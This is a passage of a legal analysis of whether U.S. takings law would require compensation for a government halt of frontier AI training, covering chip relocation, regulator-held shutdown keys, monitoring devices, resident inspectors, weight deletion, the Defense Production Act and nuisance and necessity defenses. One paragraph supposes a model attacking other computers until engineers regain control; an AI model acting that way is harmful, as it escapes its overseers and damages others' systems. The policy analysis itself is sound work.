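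The government would answer that the raisin growers lost the raisins, while the chip owner would keep nearly all the benefit of the chips. The owner would still earn money from them, and the government would get no use of them. The law already limits where people may store explosives and radioactive material without treating those limits as seizures. MIRI's comparison with cloud customers helps the government less, because those customers chose to work remotely.

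The answer would probably depend on who holds the chips and on what terms. If the company can choose among several private facilities, sign its own contract, and later sell the chips or move them to another approved site, the order looks like a storage rule. If a government agency or its contractor holds the chips and the company cannot get them back, the order looks much more like the raisin program.

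If chips are moved to another data center, the owner of that building might have a better takings claim than the owner of the chips. MIRI's draft treaty depends on space being available for small clusters that have to move. If the government forced a data center to house a competitor's chips for years, a third party would be occupying the building, as in *Loretto*. The government could avoid the problem by renting space from willing owners or building its own.

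### Keys, cameras and inspectors

Researchers have proposed AI chips that run only with a cryptographic key that a regulator must periodically renew. This would let the government shut down a data center remotely. A company could argue that whoever holds the key controls the chips, just as a person with the only key to a warehouse controls the warehouse. In *Pewee Coal*, the Supreme Court found a taking even though the owner's own managers ran the mine. A government that could disable every chip in a data center at any moment might have more power over it than the government had over the mine.

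But the mine owners in *Central Eureka* also needed official permission, and faced prison if they operated without it. A lock enforces the same kind of restriction by technical means. If the key can only switch the chips off, the government still cannot use them, and a court would probably treat the lock as a way of enforcing a regulation. The company's claim would be much stronger if the key also let officials run their own programs on the chips or decide which customers to serve. A statute could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to renew the key automatically for any owner that follows the rules.

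Tamper-proof cameras and monitoring devices raise the *Loretto* problem more directly. A government-owned box bolted into a server rack for the rack's life is a permanent occupation, and even a small one counts. After *Horne*, the owner could probably make the same argument about a device fixed to the chips. The government would compare the box to a smoke detector, or to the electronic devices that federal rules require in most long-haul trucks to record drivers' hours.

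The footnote in *Loretto* suggests that the statute should require the data center owner to buy and own an approved device, so that the government occupies nothing. Businesses routinely pay for safety equipment that the law requires. An owner might tamper with its own device, but the statute could address that risk with seals, inspections and penalties, without giving the government title. Even if a court found a taking, compensation for a few inches of rack space would be small, provided that the device did not slow the chips or expose secrets.

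Resident inspectors are a harder case than cameras. MIRI's draft would keep them on site at all times, or 8,760 hours a year, while the organizers in *Cedar Point* could enter a farm for at most 360 hours a year. If access alone decided the claim, the company would win easily.

The government would rely on the exceptions for inspections and permits. Federal inspectors already work inside slaughterhouses whenever the slaughterhouses are operating, and nuclear plants must give resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission rent-free office space. These arrangements suggest that the exceptions can cover a constant presence if the industry needs a license or official approval to operate and the inspectors are there to check its safety.

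The company would respond that running computers is an ordinary use of property, not a privilege that the government grants. *Horne* partly supports this argument. In that case, the government argued that giving up some raisins was a condition of selling the rest, much as Monsanto had given up secrecy in return for permission to sell pesticides. Roberts rejected the comparison, writing, "Raisins are not dangerous pesticides; they are a healthy snack." By that reasoning, the government may demand more in return for permission to sell something dangerous.

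So the government would have to persuade a court that large AI clusters are more like pesticides than raisins. If it did, stationing resident inspectors would probably not be a per se taking, because checking for prohibited training is the whole purpose of the permit. This argument would be weaker for a cluster too small to train a dangerous model, or for inspectors who collected information for other purposes. Congress could also provide for claims in advance. Its 1998 law implementing the Chemical Weapons Convention lets companies sue the United States for compensation if an international inspection takes their property.

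### Deleting the weights

An order to delete model weights would end every right the developer has in them. The developer could not run, sell or improve the model, or keep a copy for later. In *Loretto*, the Supreme Court explained that a physical occupation is so serious because it affects all of an owner's rights at once instead of removing one of them. Deletion would also affect them all, and more thoroughly, since the owner in *Loretto* kept her building.

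On the other hand, the government would acquire nothing if a developer deleted its own weights. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan* (2020), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit considered a Maryland ban on bump stocks, devices that make a semiautomatic rifle fire much faster. It held that the ban was not a per se taking because the law did not make owners hand the devices to the state or to anyone acting for it. One judge dissented on that point. The government could argue that a developer who deletes its weights is in the same position, and that a per se rule for physical property should not cover a file in any case. Judges disagree about whether such rules apply to trade secrets, as the split in the tobacco ingredients case showed.

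The distinction in *Hogan* is hard to defend from the owner's point of view. If the government must pay for a model it confiscates but not for one it orders destroyed, it has a reason to choose destruction. Still, the Supreme Court's recent cases are about appropriation, and a judge who follows their wording closely could easily agree with the Fourth Circuit. The developer would then have to win under *Lucas* or *Penn Central*.

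The result could change if the government kept a copy of the model. Officials might want one to study its dangers or to check that other developers had not stolen it. The government would then possess the asset, and *Horne* would become the natural precedent. The same could happen if the developer had to lock its only copy in a government vault until the halt ended. A private vault under the developer's own contract would be legally safer for the government, and it would leave the developer with something valuable if the halt were lifted.

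Physically destroying the chips raises the same question, and the government might also claim an emergency. Officials who removed the chips before destroying them would have taken possession of them. The government would have a better argument if its order let the owner scrap the chips or sell them to an approved foreign buyer.

### The Defense Production Act

A president who wanted to act before Congress passed a halt statute might turn to the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president broad power over industry for national defense. The original act allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a group that monitors federal spending. The DPA therefore no longer authorizes the president to seize a data center.

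The military draft statute might authorize a seizure. One provision still lets the president take over a plant that refuses certain military orders, in return for fair compensation, but it is designed to get goods produced for the armed forces. Without a statute authorizing it, a seizure would probably fail. When President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills in 1952 to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* that he had no authority to do so, and the owners got their mills back.

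The DPA's remaining power to compel companies is in Title I. It lets the president make a company accept government orders and fill them ahead of other customers' orders, and "allocate" materials, services and facilities to promote national defense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), the president must find that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without causing appreciable hardship in the civilian market. The statute requires those findings for controls on a material's general distribution.

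If the Defense Department used a priority order to claim the 40% of the campus's computing that the company had used for training, training would stop on those chips without a ban. The order would in effect requisition the company's output, because the company could not refuse. But the government would pay for the computing as a customer, so the company would have little to claim unless the price was too low. Other customers whose orders were delayed would probably have no takings claim under *Omnia*, and the DPA also protects the company if they sue it for breaking their contracts.

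An order to reserve the computing without using it would be riskier. Federal regulations under the DPA allow a "set-aside," which makes a company hold capacity in anticipation of government orders. If the orders never came, the chips would sit idle. When the Court of Claims refused the government a new trial in *Central Eureka Mining Company v. United States*, it noted that in an earlier case, a wartime order freezing silk in its owners' hands until the government requisitioned it had itself counted as a taking. The Supreme Court later reversed the Court of Claims on the gold mines at issue in *Central Eureka*, which weakens the comparison. But a set-aside looks more like the silk order, because that order was a step toward acquiring the silk, while the government never planned to acquire the mines.

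The allocation power is the closest to a shutdown power. L-208 relied on a wartime allocation law with very similar wording, so a president could try to copy L-208 and order AI companies to stop training to save scarce chips or electricity for defense. If a court upheld the order, the government could use *Central Eureka* as a strong answer to claims that it had seized anything.

A court might not get that far. A halt would aim to prevent dangerous models, not to relieve a shortage, and companies would call the shortage a pretext. In 1958 the Supreme Court tolerated a similar gap between L-208's stated aim and its main purpose, but it was reviewing a wartime order. In recent years it has required clear authority from Congress for executive decisions of vast economic importance. Presidents also mostly use the DPA to increase supply. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act to boost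 U.S. gas* (2026) reports that the Trump administration turned to DPA funding in October 2026 to raise gasoline and diesel output. The act's main use on AI training so far was much milder than a halt. In 2023 President Biden relied on it to make developers report their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

Congress may soon narrow the act. In April 2026, a House committee voted 41 to 0 for a bill that would limit priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. The bill would also extend the act to September 30, 2031. If it becomes law, a president would probably have to declare a national emergency before using priority orders against AI training.

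Most of the act is due to expire on December 11, 2026. A stopgap funding law (Congressional Record, 2026) extended it from September 30, and the president signed that law on September 2, according to GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). Congress has recently extended the act through funding and defense bills, but Cohen (2026), in *BGOV Budget*, reported on December 7 that negotiators had not yet reached a deal on either. Congress has let the act lapse before, most recently in October and November 2025.

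The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) lists four sections of the act that would remain in force if the rest lapsed. One of them allows the government to sponsor voluntary agreements among companies for national defense. Companies that join get a defense against antitrust suits, which competitors would otherwise risk if they agreed to stop making a product. If the leading developers paused training under such an agreement, and the government had not threatened them into it, they would have no takings claim because nobody would have ordered them to stop.

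## When a ban destroys all of a property's value

When the gold mine owners lost in 1958, no fixed rule covered regulations that left property idle. Under the *Lucas* rule, the government must now pay if a regulation removes every economically beneficial use of a piece of land, with an exception for nuisances. A company under a shutdown order would want to use this rule, but courts rarely find a total loss, and most of the value on an AI campus is in equipment, not land.

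### Two lots on the Isle of Palms

The rule comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992). In 1986 David Lucas paid $975,000 for two lots on a South Carolina barrier island. The adjacent lots already had houses, and he had plans drawn up to build houses on his. A 1988 state law to protect beaches barred him from building anything habitable there, though he could still put up a small deck or wooden walkway. A state trial court found that the law had made the lots worthless and awarded him about $1.2 million. South Carolina's highest court reversed, reasoning that the state owes nothing when it prevents serious harm to the public.

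The U.S. Supreme Court sided with Lucas and sent the case back. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that losing every productive use of land is much the same for an owner as losing the land itself. He also thought that when a government orders land to stay idle, there is a higher risk that it is getting a public benefit, such as a nature reserve, at one owner's expense. Holmes had worried in *Mahon* that government could hardly function if it paid for every loss it caused, but Scalia thought total losses were too rare for paying for them to cause that problem.

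The case rested on a finding that the lots were worthless, which South Carolina had failed to challenge in time. Justice Anthony Kennedy agreed with the result but called this a "curious finding" for beachfront property. An AI company could not expect a similar finding to go unchallenged, because the federal government would bring in its own appraisers.

### How little value can defeat a claim

Justice John Paul Stevens objected in his dissent that an owner who lost 95% of a property's value would get nothing, while an owner who lost all of it would be paid in full. Scalia conceded that this would sometimes happen, but answered that the first owner could still sue under the *Penn Central* balancing test and that takings law already has many all-or-nothing results. For example, the government pays full price when it builds a highway across someone's land, but a neighbor whose land loses 95%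 of its value because of the highway may get nothing.

An owner can lose nearly all of a property's value and still not qualify under *Lucas*, as happened in *Palazzolo v. Rhode Island* (2001). Anthony Palazzolo owned 18 acres on the coast, much of it wetland that state regulators would not let him fill. He sought $3,150,000, a figure that the U.S. Supreme Court traced to an appraiser's estimate for a 74-lot subdivision. The regulators would have let him build one house on higher ground, which made that part worth $200,000. That was only about 6% of what he said the land was worth, and he argued that the state could not escape *Lucas* by leaving him "a few crumbs of value."

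The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that a state cannot avoid paying by leaving an owner a "token interest." But it held that land with room for a substantial house was not economically idle, so Palazzolo had to rely on *Penn Central*.

The Federal Circuit found a taking under *Lucas* in *Lost Tree Village Corp. v. United States* (2015), where the owner had even less value left. The Army Corps of Engineers had refused to let a Florida developer fill a wetland lot of about five acres, which was worth about $4.2 million with a permit and $27,500 without one. The court reasoned that *Lucas* applies to a property with no economic use even if somebody would pay a little for it.

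No case has fixed the threshold, but it seems to lie between those two. On the hypothetical $10 billion campus, Palazzolo's 6% would be $600 million. If a buyer would pay that much to use the campus for something else, a *Lucas* claim for the whole campus would probably fail. Even for land, the rule applies in only a small number of cases each year, according to Legal Planet's *On This Date in History* (2020).

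### Whether the rule covers chips

The government would quote Scalia's opinion in *Lucas* in any case about chips. He wrote that because states have traditionally controlled commerce closely, an owner of personal property (movable goods) "ought to be aware" that a new regulation might make it "economically worthless," at least if its only productive use is sale or manufacture for sale.

The company would quote that qualification because it makes money by running the chips in its data centers rather than selling them, much as a landlord makes money by renting out a building. The government would reply that "at least" introduces the clearest case and does not exclude others, and that selling computing to customers is also commerce.

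Scalia relied on the U.S. Supreme Court's *Andrus v. Allard* (1979). Federal conservation rules banned the sale of eagle feathers, including those in Native American artifacts older than the laws protecting the birds. Traders in these artifacts sued, and the Court held that the ban was not a taking. It compared ownership to a bundle of rights and reasoned that destroying one "strand" is not a taking if the owner keeps the rest. The traders could still keep the artifacts, move them, give them away or leave them to their heirs, and perhaps charge people to look at them. The Court also cited cases from around the time of Prohibition, when sellers had alcohol they could no longer sell in the United States.

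*Allard* is an imperfect match for a shutdown order. The traders could still use their goods but not sell them, whereas a chip owner would lose the use of its chips and keep a right to sell that is worth little if no buyer may run them either. The Court also doubted that the artifacts had lost all their economic value, so it did not have to decide what happens when movable goods become worthless. It called lost profits a "slender reed" for a takings claim when no physical restriction accompanies them. A company could argue that it faced such a restriction if officials had locked or unplugged its chips.

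*Horne*, the raisin case, gave owners a new argument. The Ninth Circuit had ruled against the growers partly because it thought the Takings Clause protected personal property less than land, and the U.S. Supreme Court reversed. *Property Rights After Horne* recounts that Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the government has a categorical duty to pay "when it takes your car," just as it does for a home. Kieser, a lawyer at the Pacific Legal Foundation, which represents property owners, concludes that land and personal property now have the same protected status. The foundation's *Property rights & the Roberts Court* reads the case the same way. If they are right, courts should treat a law that makes chips useless like one that makes a beach lot useless.

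The narrower reading fits the opinion better. Roberts put aside Scalia's sentence about movable goods because it concerned regulation, whereas the raisin program took the goods themselves. He reasoned that people do not expect the government to carry their property away, whatever they expect from regulation. He neither endorsed nor rejected the sentence, so it remains an obstacle for an owner whose chips the government has only switched off. *Property Rights After Horne* also concludes that the opinion established nothing new beyond the duty to pay for personal property that the government appropriates.

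Lower courts have mostly favored the government. In *United States v. Timothy P. Kornwolf*, a man who had sold a feathered dance shield to an undercover officer for $7,000 argued that newer Supreme Court cases were more favorable to owners than *Allard*. The Eighth Circuit still followed *Allard*. In *Holliday Amusement v. South Carolina* (2007), the Fourth Circuit cited Scalia's sentence in rejecting a claim over video gambling machines the state had outlawed. The court made the same distinction between land and personal property in its 2020 bump stock decision, five years after *Horne*.

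The gambling machines are the most like AI chips of these examples, because their owner made money by operating them. That weakens the argument that Scalia's sentence covers only merchandise. But the Fourth Circuit also stressed that gambling is a traditionally regulated business, and it is harder to say that about training AI models.

Model weights are neither land nor movable goods, and judges disagree about whether per se rules cover trade secrets. A developer ordered to delete its weights would have to persuade a court to extend *Lucas* further than a claim over chips would require.

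### Choosing the denominator

A court that did extend the rule would still have to define the denominator, the whole property against which it measures the owner's loss. The Federalist Society's *Finding the Denominator in Regulatory Takings Cases* gives the example of a ban on using one acre, which is a total loss to someone who owns only that acre but a 10% loss to someone who owns it as part of a ten-acre parcel.

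Holmes and Brandeis disagreed about this in *Mahon*, where Holmes looked at the coal and Brandeis at the whole property. *Penn Central* adopted Brandeis's approach. New York City had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal, and the owner claimed that the city had taken all its rights to the air above the terminal. The Court instead considered the "parcel as a whole." According to the Center for Progressive Reform's *Murr v. Wisconsin*, the owner lost because it could still operate the terminal at a profit. In 1987 the Court upheld a Pennsylvania mining law nearly identical to the Kohler Act. The coal that companies had to leave in the ground was less than 2% of what they owned.

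*Penn Central* and *Allard* defeat the simplest claim against a training ban, that it destroys 100% of the right to train, because that right is only one part of what the company owns. But the government cannot make the denominator as large as it likes. In *Penn Central*, New York's highest court had taken account of the owner's other properties near the station, and Scalia called that approach "unsupportable" in *Lucas*. A company with ten campuses in different states should not have to measure the loss of one against the value of all ten.

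The most detailed guidance comes from *Murr v. Wisconsin* (2017). Four siblings owned two adjoining lots on a river, one with a cabin and one empty, and wanted to sell the empty one. Local rules treated the undersized lots as a single property because the same people owned both, so the siblings could not sell or develop either separately. The two lots were worth $698,300 together under the rules and $771,000 as separate building sites, a loss of less than 10%. The percentage loss on the empty lot alone would have been much larger. The siblings' appraiser valued it at $40,000 if nobody could build on it, and the other figures imply it was worth about $400,000 as a building site.

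The U.S. Supreme Court treated the lots as one property. Writing for the majority, Kennedy considered whether a reasonable owner would expect the lots to count as one parcel or two. He told courts to look at how state and local law divides the land, the land's physical features, and whether the restricted part adds value to the rest.

Roberts dissented, although the result did not trouble him. He would have used the property boundaries set by state law, then asked whether the regulation went too far. He argued that the majority's test counts the government's reasons twice, once when a court defines the property and again when it decides whether there was a taking. In his example, someone buys two neighboring lots from different owners, and turtles are then found nesting on the beach beside one of them. If the state bans all use of that lot, the owner has a strong *Lucas* claim, but loses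 it if a court treats the two lots as one property. Three of the five justices in the *Murr* majority have since left the Court, so the test may not last.

Courts would have to adapt the *Murr* factors to a data center. Companies buy, lease and pledge chips separately from buildings, which favors measuring the loss against the chips alone. But the chips need the campus's power and cooling, and the building is worth more with chips inside, which favors measuring it against everything together. Counting only the chips used for training would be hard to defend, since the company can switch them to inference.

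Ownership may decide what property a court measures the loss against. If a leasing company owns only the chips on a campus, a court can measure its loss only against the chips. A court would be less sympathetic to a company that moved its training chips into a new subsidiary just before a halt, because the *Murr* majority was wary of owners who redraw boundaries when they see a regulation coming.

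### The campus under a training ban

Suppose the campus's $2.4 billion of training chips lose half their value when the company moves them to inference. The loss is $1.2 billion, which is 50% of the value of the training chips, 20% of the value of all the chips, or 12% of the value of the campus.

None of these is close to a total loss. Even if every developer moved its chips to inference at once and the glut halved the value of all the chips on the campus, the company would lose $3 billion, or 30% of the campus's value. A *Lucas* claim against a training ban would therefore fail under any denominator a court is likely to choose. So would a claim against a consolidation order, as long as the owner could keep using the chips for permitted work.

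### The campus switched off

Whether a full shutdown would destroy all of an AI campus's value depends on what the land, buildings and power connection would still sell for. Nobody has sold a large AI campus that is barred from running AI chips, so any figure is a guess. An order limited to AI chips might still allow ordinary servers, and the building could then store data or host websites. A manufacturer might want the site for its power connection. Utilities have had to wait years for large transformers and might buy the ones on the campus. But cooling systems built for AI chips have few other uses, and many owners of idle campuses would be trying to sell at once.

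Suppose the chips are worth nothing, the value of the land and buildings falls from $2.5 billion to $1 billion, and the value of the power and cooling equipment falls from $1.5 billion to $500 million.

| Property the court measures | Value before the halt | Loss under a training ban | Loss under a shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips used for training | $2.4 billion | 50% | 100% |
| All chips | $6 billion | 20% | 100% |
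| Land, buildings, power and cooling | $4 billion | None | 62.5% |
| Whole campus | $10 billion | 12% | 85% |

The remaining $1.5 billion is 15% of the campus's value, more than twice the 6% that Palazzolo's property kept, which was enough to defeat his claim. The campus would fall below 6% only if everything except the chips sold for less than $600 million. That might happen at a remote site with no other industry nearby, so a few owners could have a plausible claim for a whole campus.

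Most companies would do better to ask the court to measure the loss in value of the chips alone, but then they would be claiming for movable goods. A company could try to argue that chips bolted into racks are fixtures, objects so firmly attached to a building that the law treats them as part of the land. But if the chips are part of the land, the land belongs in the denominator too, and the loss falls back to 85%.

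Dividing the ownership does not solve the problem. If a leasing company owns the chips and a joint venture owns the rest, the leasing company loses all of its property's value but owns no land, while the joint venture owns the land but still has property worth $1.5 billion.

A footnote in *Lucas* also weakens the joint venture's claim. Scalia wrote there that a law which destroys the value of land without being aimed at land can "perhaps" never be a taking, and he gave a general ban on making alcohol as an example. An order against running AI chips looks like that kind of law, though one that closed particular data centers by name would look more like a regulation of land.

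Idle chips might also keep some value if buyers expected the government to lift the order, and the government would argue that the loss was therefore not total. The owner would have a good answer in *Lost Tree*, because the hope of using something later is not a present use. But the owner's position would be much weaker if the order had an end date, since the Supreme Court has refused to treat the months of a temporary ban as a separate piece of property.

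Destroying the chips or deleting the weights would come closest to a total loss, because nothing would be left to switch back on. A claim over chips would raise the same questions about movable goods and the denominator. The denominator would be less of an obstacle for a claim over weights, because a developer can license a model or run it in another building, so a court has little reason to count the weights as part of the campus. Seizure is already a per se taking, so an owner would not need the *Lucas* rule. That leaves permanent shutdown, destruction and deletion as the orders that could plausibly meet the rule, and in most cases only if a court extended it beyond land.

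## Whether a dangerous use can be banned without payment

A company that lost everything under a shutdown order might still get no compensation, because the *Lucas* rule has an exception for nuisances. The government would probably make a broader argument, and make it against every claim over a halt, large or small:

1. Nobody owns a right to use property in a way that endangers the public.
2. Training frontier models endangers the public.
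3. A ban on frontier training therefore takes nothing that anyone owned.

If a court accepted both premises, the size of the company's loss would not matter. Older cases strongly support the first premise, though *Lucas* weakened it. The second premise depends on evidence about a harm that has not happened.

### Breweries, bricks and cedar trees

In 1880 Kansas voters banned the manufacture and sale of alcohol, except for medical, scientific and mechanical purposes. Several brewers had built their plants when beer was legal, and the buildings and machinery were worth little for anything else. Lawyers for one partnership said the ban destroyed $55,000 of its brewery's $60,000 value.

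The brewers lost at the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887). The elder Justice John Marshall Harlan wrote that owners hold all property on the understanding that they will not use it to injure the community. He concluded that a ban on a use that valid legislation declares harmful to health, morals or safety "cannot, in any just sense, be deemed a taking." Kansas had also never promised the brewers that its liquor laws would stay the same.

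Later cases applied this reasoning to businesses and property that were harmful only because of what was nearby. In *Hadacheck v. Sebastian* (1915), the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in an area where houses had grown up around a brickyard. The owner said his land was worth $800,000 for making bricks and $60,000 for anything else. The Court noted that he could still dig up his clay and make bricks elsewhere, though he said that would not be profitable.

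*Miller v. Schoene* (1928) went further by allowing a state to destroy property. A fungus that lives on red cedars was ruining Virginia's apple crop, and a state official ordered landowners to cut down cedars growing near orchards. The owners could keep the wood but got nothing for the lost trees. The Court reasoned that Virginia had to sacrifice either the cedars or the apple trees, and could choose to save the apple trees because they were worth more to the public.

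The Court reaffirmed this line of decisions five to four in *Keystone Bituminous Coal Association v. DeBenedictis* (1987), the second Pennsylvania mining case. Justice Stevens wrote for the majority that a state takes nothing when it stops a nuisance, since nobody has a right to create one. Chief Justice Rehnquist dissented, arguing that the nuisance exception was narrow and had never allowed a state to wipe out a property's whole value.

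The brewers and the brickmaker each claimed to have lost about 92% of their property's value, more than the 85% that the hypothetical $10 billion campus would lose in a shutdown. If these were the only relevant cases, the government would very likely owe nothing.

### What *Lucas* left of the argument

In *Lucas*, South Carolina relied on *Mugler* and its successors, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the argument. Scalia thought judges could not reliably tell a law that prevents harm from one that confers a benefit. A legislature could describe the same ban on beach houses as protecting the coast from damage or as giving the public a nature preserve. He wrote in a footnote that the rule would amount to "a test of whether the legislature has a stupid staff" if a legislature only had to describe its law as preventing harm.

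He also reinterpreted the older cases as showing that government may reduce property values for many good reasons without paying. In his view, none of them involved a claim that a law had eliminated all the value of someone's land. When a law does that, background principles excuse the government from paying only if the law does no more than a court could have done in a nuisance suit.

Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out in his U.S. Supreme Court dissent that the earlier cases had not required a banned use to be a nuisance under the common law, the law judges make through their decisions. The brewery in *Mugler* was not a common-law nuisance, and in *Miller* the Court had declined to decide whether the cedars were one.

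One of Scalia's examples would help the government. If someone discovers that a nuclear power plant stands on an earthquake fault, the state can order the owner to remove it without paying, even if that leaves the land with no productive use. The use was always unlawful, although nobody knew it when the plant opened. The government would argue that frontier training was always unlawful in the same way. An AI company would answer that geologists can locate a fault, while experts disagree about whether the danger from AI exists.

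*Lucas* limits the government's argument only when a law removes all the value of land, or of chips if a court extends the rule to them. Most claims over a halt would involve smaller losses, and the government could still rely on *Mugler* in those cases, at least as one consideration among several.

The argument also covers only the dangerous use. In *Mugler*, Justice Stephen Field objected to letting Kansas destroy a brewer's bottles and glasses along with his beer. He thought that if the use of a building is a nuisance, the remedy is to stop that use. A training ban would meet his objection, but a shutdown order stops inference too. On the hypothetical campus, the training ban costs the company $1.2 billion and the shutdown costs $8.5 billion. If a court accepted that training was a nuisance but inference was not, the government could not use this argument against a claim for the other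 $7.3 billion, unless it could show that only a shutdown would reliably stop the training.

### The plant at Barnwell

The most similar case about a new technology concerns nuclear fuel reprocessing. A reprocessing plant can separate uranium and plutonium from a power station's spent fuel for use in new fuel, but plutonium can also be used in nuclear weapons.

Congress let private companies into the nuclear industry in 1954 if they obtained licenses. The regulator could not issue a license that would be "inimical to the common defense and security" or to public health and safety. Federal officials then spent years urging companies to build reprocessing plants. Judge Yannello recounted in *Allied-General Nuclear Services v. United States* that officials offered access to government laboratories, suggested business partners and arranged for a private plant at Barnwell to be located on part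 of the federal Savannah River site in South Carolina.

Allied-General, the company formed to build the plant, began construction in 1971. Later that year, a court decision forced the regulator to redo its environmental reviews. The regulator let the company continue "at their own risk."

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reprocessing plant. In October 1976 President Ford said that the United States should pursue reprocessing only if it was consistent with the country's nonproliferation goals. President Carter deferred commercial reprocessing indefinitely in April 1977, and that December the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ended most of its licensing proceedings for it. The companies behind Barnwell had spent more than $200 million. President Reagan lifted the ban in 1981, but the commission did not resume the proceedings. Allied-General did not ask it to, and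 instead sued in 1983 for $500 million.

Nobody had found that the plant itself would be unsafe. For the motions before Yannello, both sides accepted that the government had given up commercial reprocessing as a "bargaining chip" in international talks. The commission thought other countries would not take American concerns about plutonium seriously if American companies kept reprocessing. The government continued to run its own reprocessing plant nearby. A president who halted AI training at home to persuade China to halt its own would be using American companies in much the same way.

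Judge Yannello ruled against the company in the Claims Court. She thought the suit was premature because the commission had never refused the license. She held that the company had no claim in any case, because it had built the plant under a licensing law already in force. She compared the company to diet-food companies that invest in an artificial sweetener and lose their money when scientists link it to cancer. Such investors must bear the loss because they would have kept the profits.

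The Federal Circuit agreed in 1988 that there was no taking, for two independent reasons described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Allied-General Nuclear Services, et al., Petitioners v. United States of America* (1988), a brief urging the Supreme Court not to take the case. First, the court relied on *Keystone* for the rule that the law does not protect any use of property that is "injurious to the safety of the general public." Second, the company knew that it needed a license and that the commission might refuse one for reasons nobody had yet thought of. Officials had encouraged the project, but they had made no contract or promise that it could operate. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

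NL Industries, a supplier, also lost. It had built a costly fleet to carry spent fuel to the Barnwell plant, and the fleet was useless without the plant. In *NL Industries, Inc. v. United States*, Judge Nichols (1988) held that *Omnia*, the steel contract case, was enough to defeat the company's claim.

The Federal Circuit's first reason is nearly the same as the government's first premise, and the court applied it to an indirect danger. The government feared that foreign governments or terrorists would make weapons from plutonium, not that the plant would have an accident. The ruling still binds the trial court that would hear most claims over a halt. But four years later, *Lucas* rejected that reasoning for cases where land loses all its value, and the Federal Circuit had no finding before it that the Barnwell property was worthless.

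The second reason would not help the government much against companies that already have data centers. Reprocessing without a license was illegal before Allied-General existed, but developers bought their chips when training a model required no federal license. A licensing law would put later investors in a position more like Allied-General's. But the Supreme Court held in *Palazzolo* that a law does not become a background principle just because someone buys property after it passes.

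AI companies would also gain little by showing that officials encouraged them to build. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four federal sites for private AI data centers, including Savannah River. Under *Allied-General*, a developer there would need a contractual promise, perhaps in its lease, that the government would let it keep training.

### Gambling machines and bump stocks

Governments often ban products that people already own, and courts have mostly rejected claims for compensation. South Carolina had allowed video gambling machines for decades before outlawing them in 1999. But in *Holliday Amusement*, the Fourth Circuit thought that anyone who invests in such a closely regulated and contentious business should expect the law to change. In *Maryland Shall Issue v. Hogan*, the same court reasoned that few kinds of personal property are more regulated than guns and devices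 like the rapid-fire triggers and bump stocks that Maryland had banned.

These decisions depend at least as much on the industry's history of regulation as on the danger of the product. That makes them weaker support for an AI halt, because governments have regulated gambling and guns for centuries but have seldom restricted the programs a company may run on its own computers.

In December 2018 the federal firearms agency reclassified bump stocks as machine guns, which ordinary people have generally been unable to acquire since 1986, and told owners to destroy them or hand them in. In *McCutchen v. United States* (2021), the Federal Circuit denied the owners compensation, reasoning that their title had always been subject to the machine gun law and to the agency's power to interpret it. The court did not hold that the government can ban any dangerous product without paying. In *Garland v.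 Cargill* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a bump stock is not a machine gun, which removed the basis for the Federal Circuit's reasoning.

No existing federal law restricts AI training the way the machine gun statute restricts machine guns. So if Congress passed a halt statute next year, the government could not easily argue that the limit had always been part of a company's title to its chips.

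An owner could also argue that the federal government lacks the "police power," the general authority to protect health and safety on which *Mugler* relied. States have that power, but Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists. In *Lane v. United States* (2020), a federal judge in Texas let a bump stock owner's claim go forward for this reason. The government could reply strongly with *Allied-General*, which applied police power reasoning to a federal agency. State nuisance law is the main source of background principles, so a company with data centers in Texas and Ohio might face a different defense in each state.

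### Destroying property in an emergency

The government has a separate defense, called necessity, which can apply even when the owner's use is harmless. The traditional example is a city that blows up a house to stop a fire from spreading.

In December 1941, as Japanese forces closed in on Manila, the U.S. Army blew up several oil companies' storage terminals there to keep the enemy from using them. The Army later paid for the fuel and equipment it had used or destroyed, but refused to pay for the terminals. The Court of Claims ruled for the companies. In *United States v. Caltex, Inc.* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision by seven votes to two, holding that the government owed nothing for destroying property to prevent its "imminent capture and use" by an advancing enemy. Justice William O. Douglas dissented because he thought the public should pay when the government sacrifices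 one owner's property for the common good.

In a footnote in *Lucas*, Scalia listed necessity among the background principles that can excuse the government from paying, and he applied it to personal property as well as land. The defense could therefore cover chips, and also weights if a court treated them the same way. If officials wiped servers to stop foreign hackers who were copying a dangerous model, the case would be very close to *Caltex*. The defense would also have a good chance of succeeding if the government ordered a data center's power cut for three days while engineers regained control of a model that was attacking other computers.

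A planned halt would not qualify for the necessity defense to a takings claim. In *TrinCo Investment Co. v. United States* (2013), the Forest Service had deliberately burned more than 1,700 acres of a company's timber while fighting wildfires. The Federal Circuit refused to dismiss the company's claim, because the defense requires an actual emergency, an imminent danger and a response that was actually needed. MIRI's draft treaty would give owners 120 days to move their chips. If the government could wait four months, it would struggle to call the danger imminent, and it could use the time to arrange payment.

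The doctrine's limits are also uncertain. In 2024 Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Neil Gorsuch, wrote that the Supreme Court had never decided whether the government must pay when police destroy an innocent person's home out of necessity. Musser suggests that the emergency cases, and states' extra freedom to protect public health, might justify some rules requiring developers to disclose information about their models, but he thinks only litigation will settle the question.

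### Proving a harm that has not happened

Under *Lucas*, a court would consider how serious the harm is, how valuable the activity is to society, whether it suits its location, and how easily either side could avoid the harm. The activity is probably not a nuisance if similar owners are still allowed to do it or have done it for a long time, although the U.S. Supreme Court said that "new knowledge" can make a previously acceptable use unlawful.

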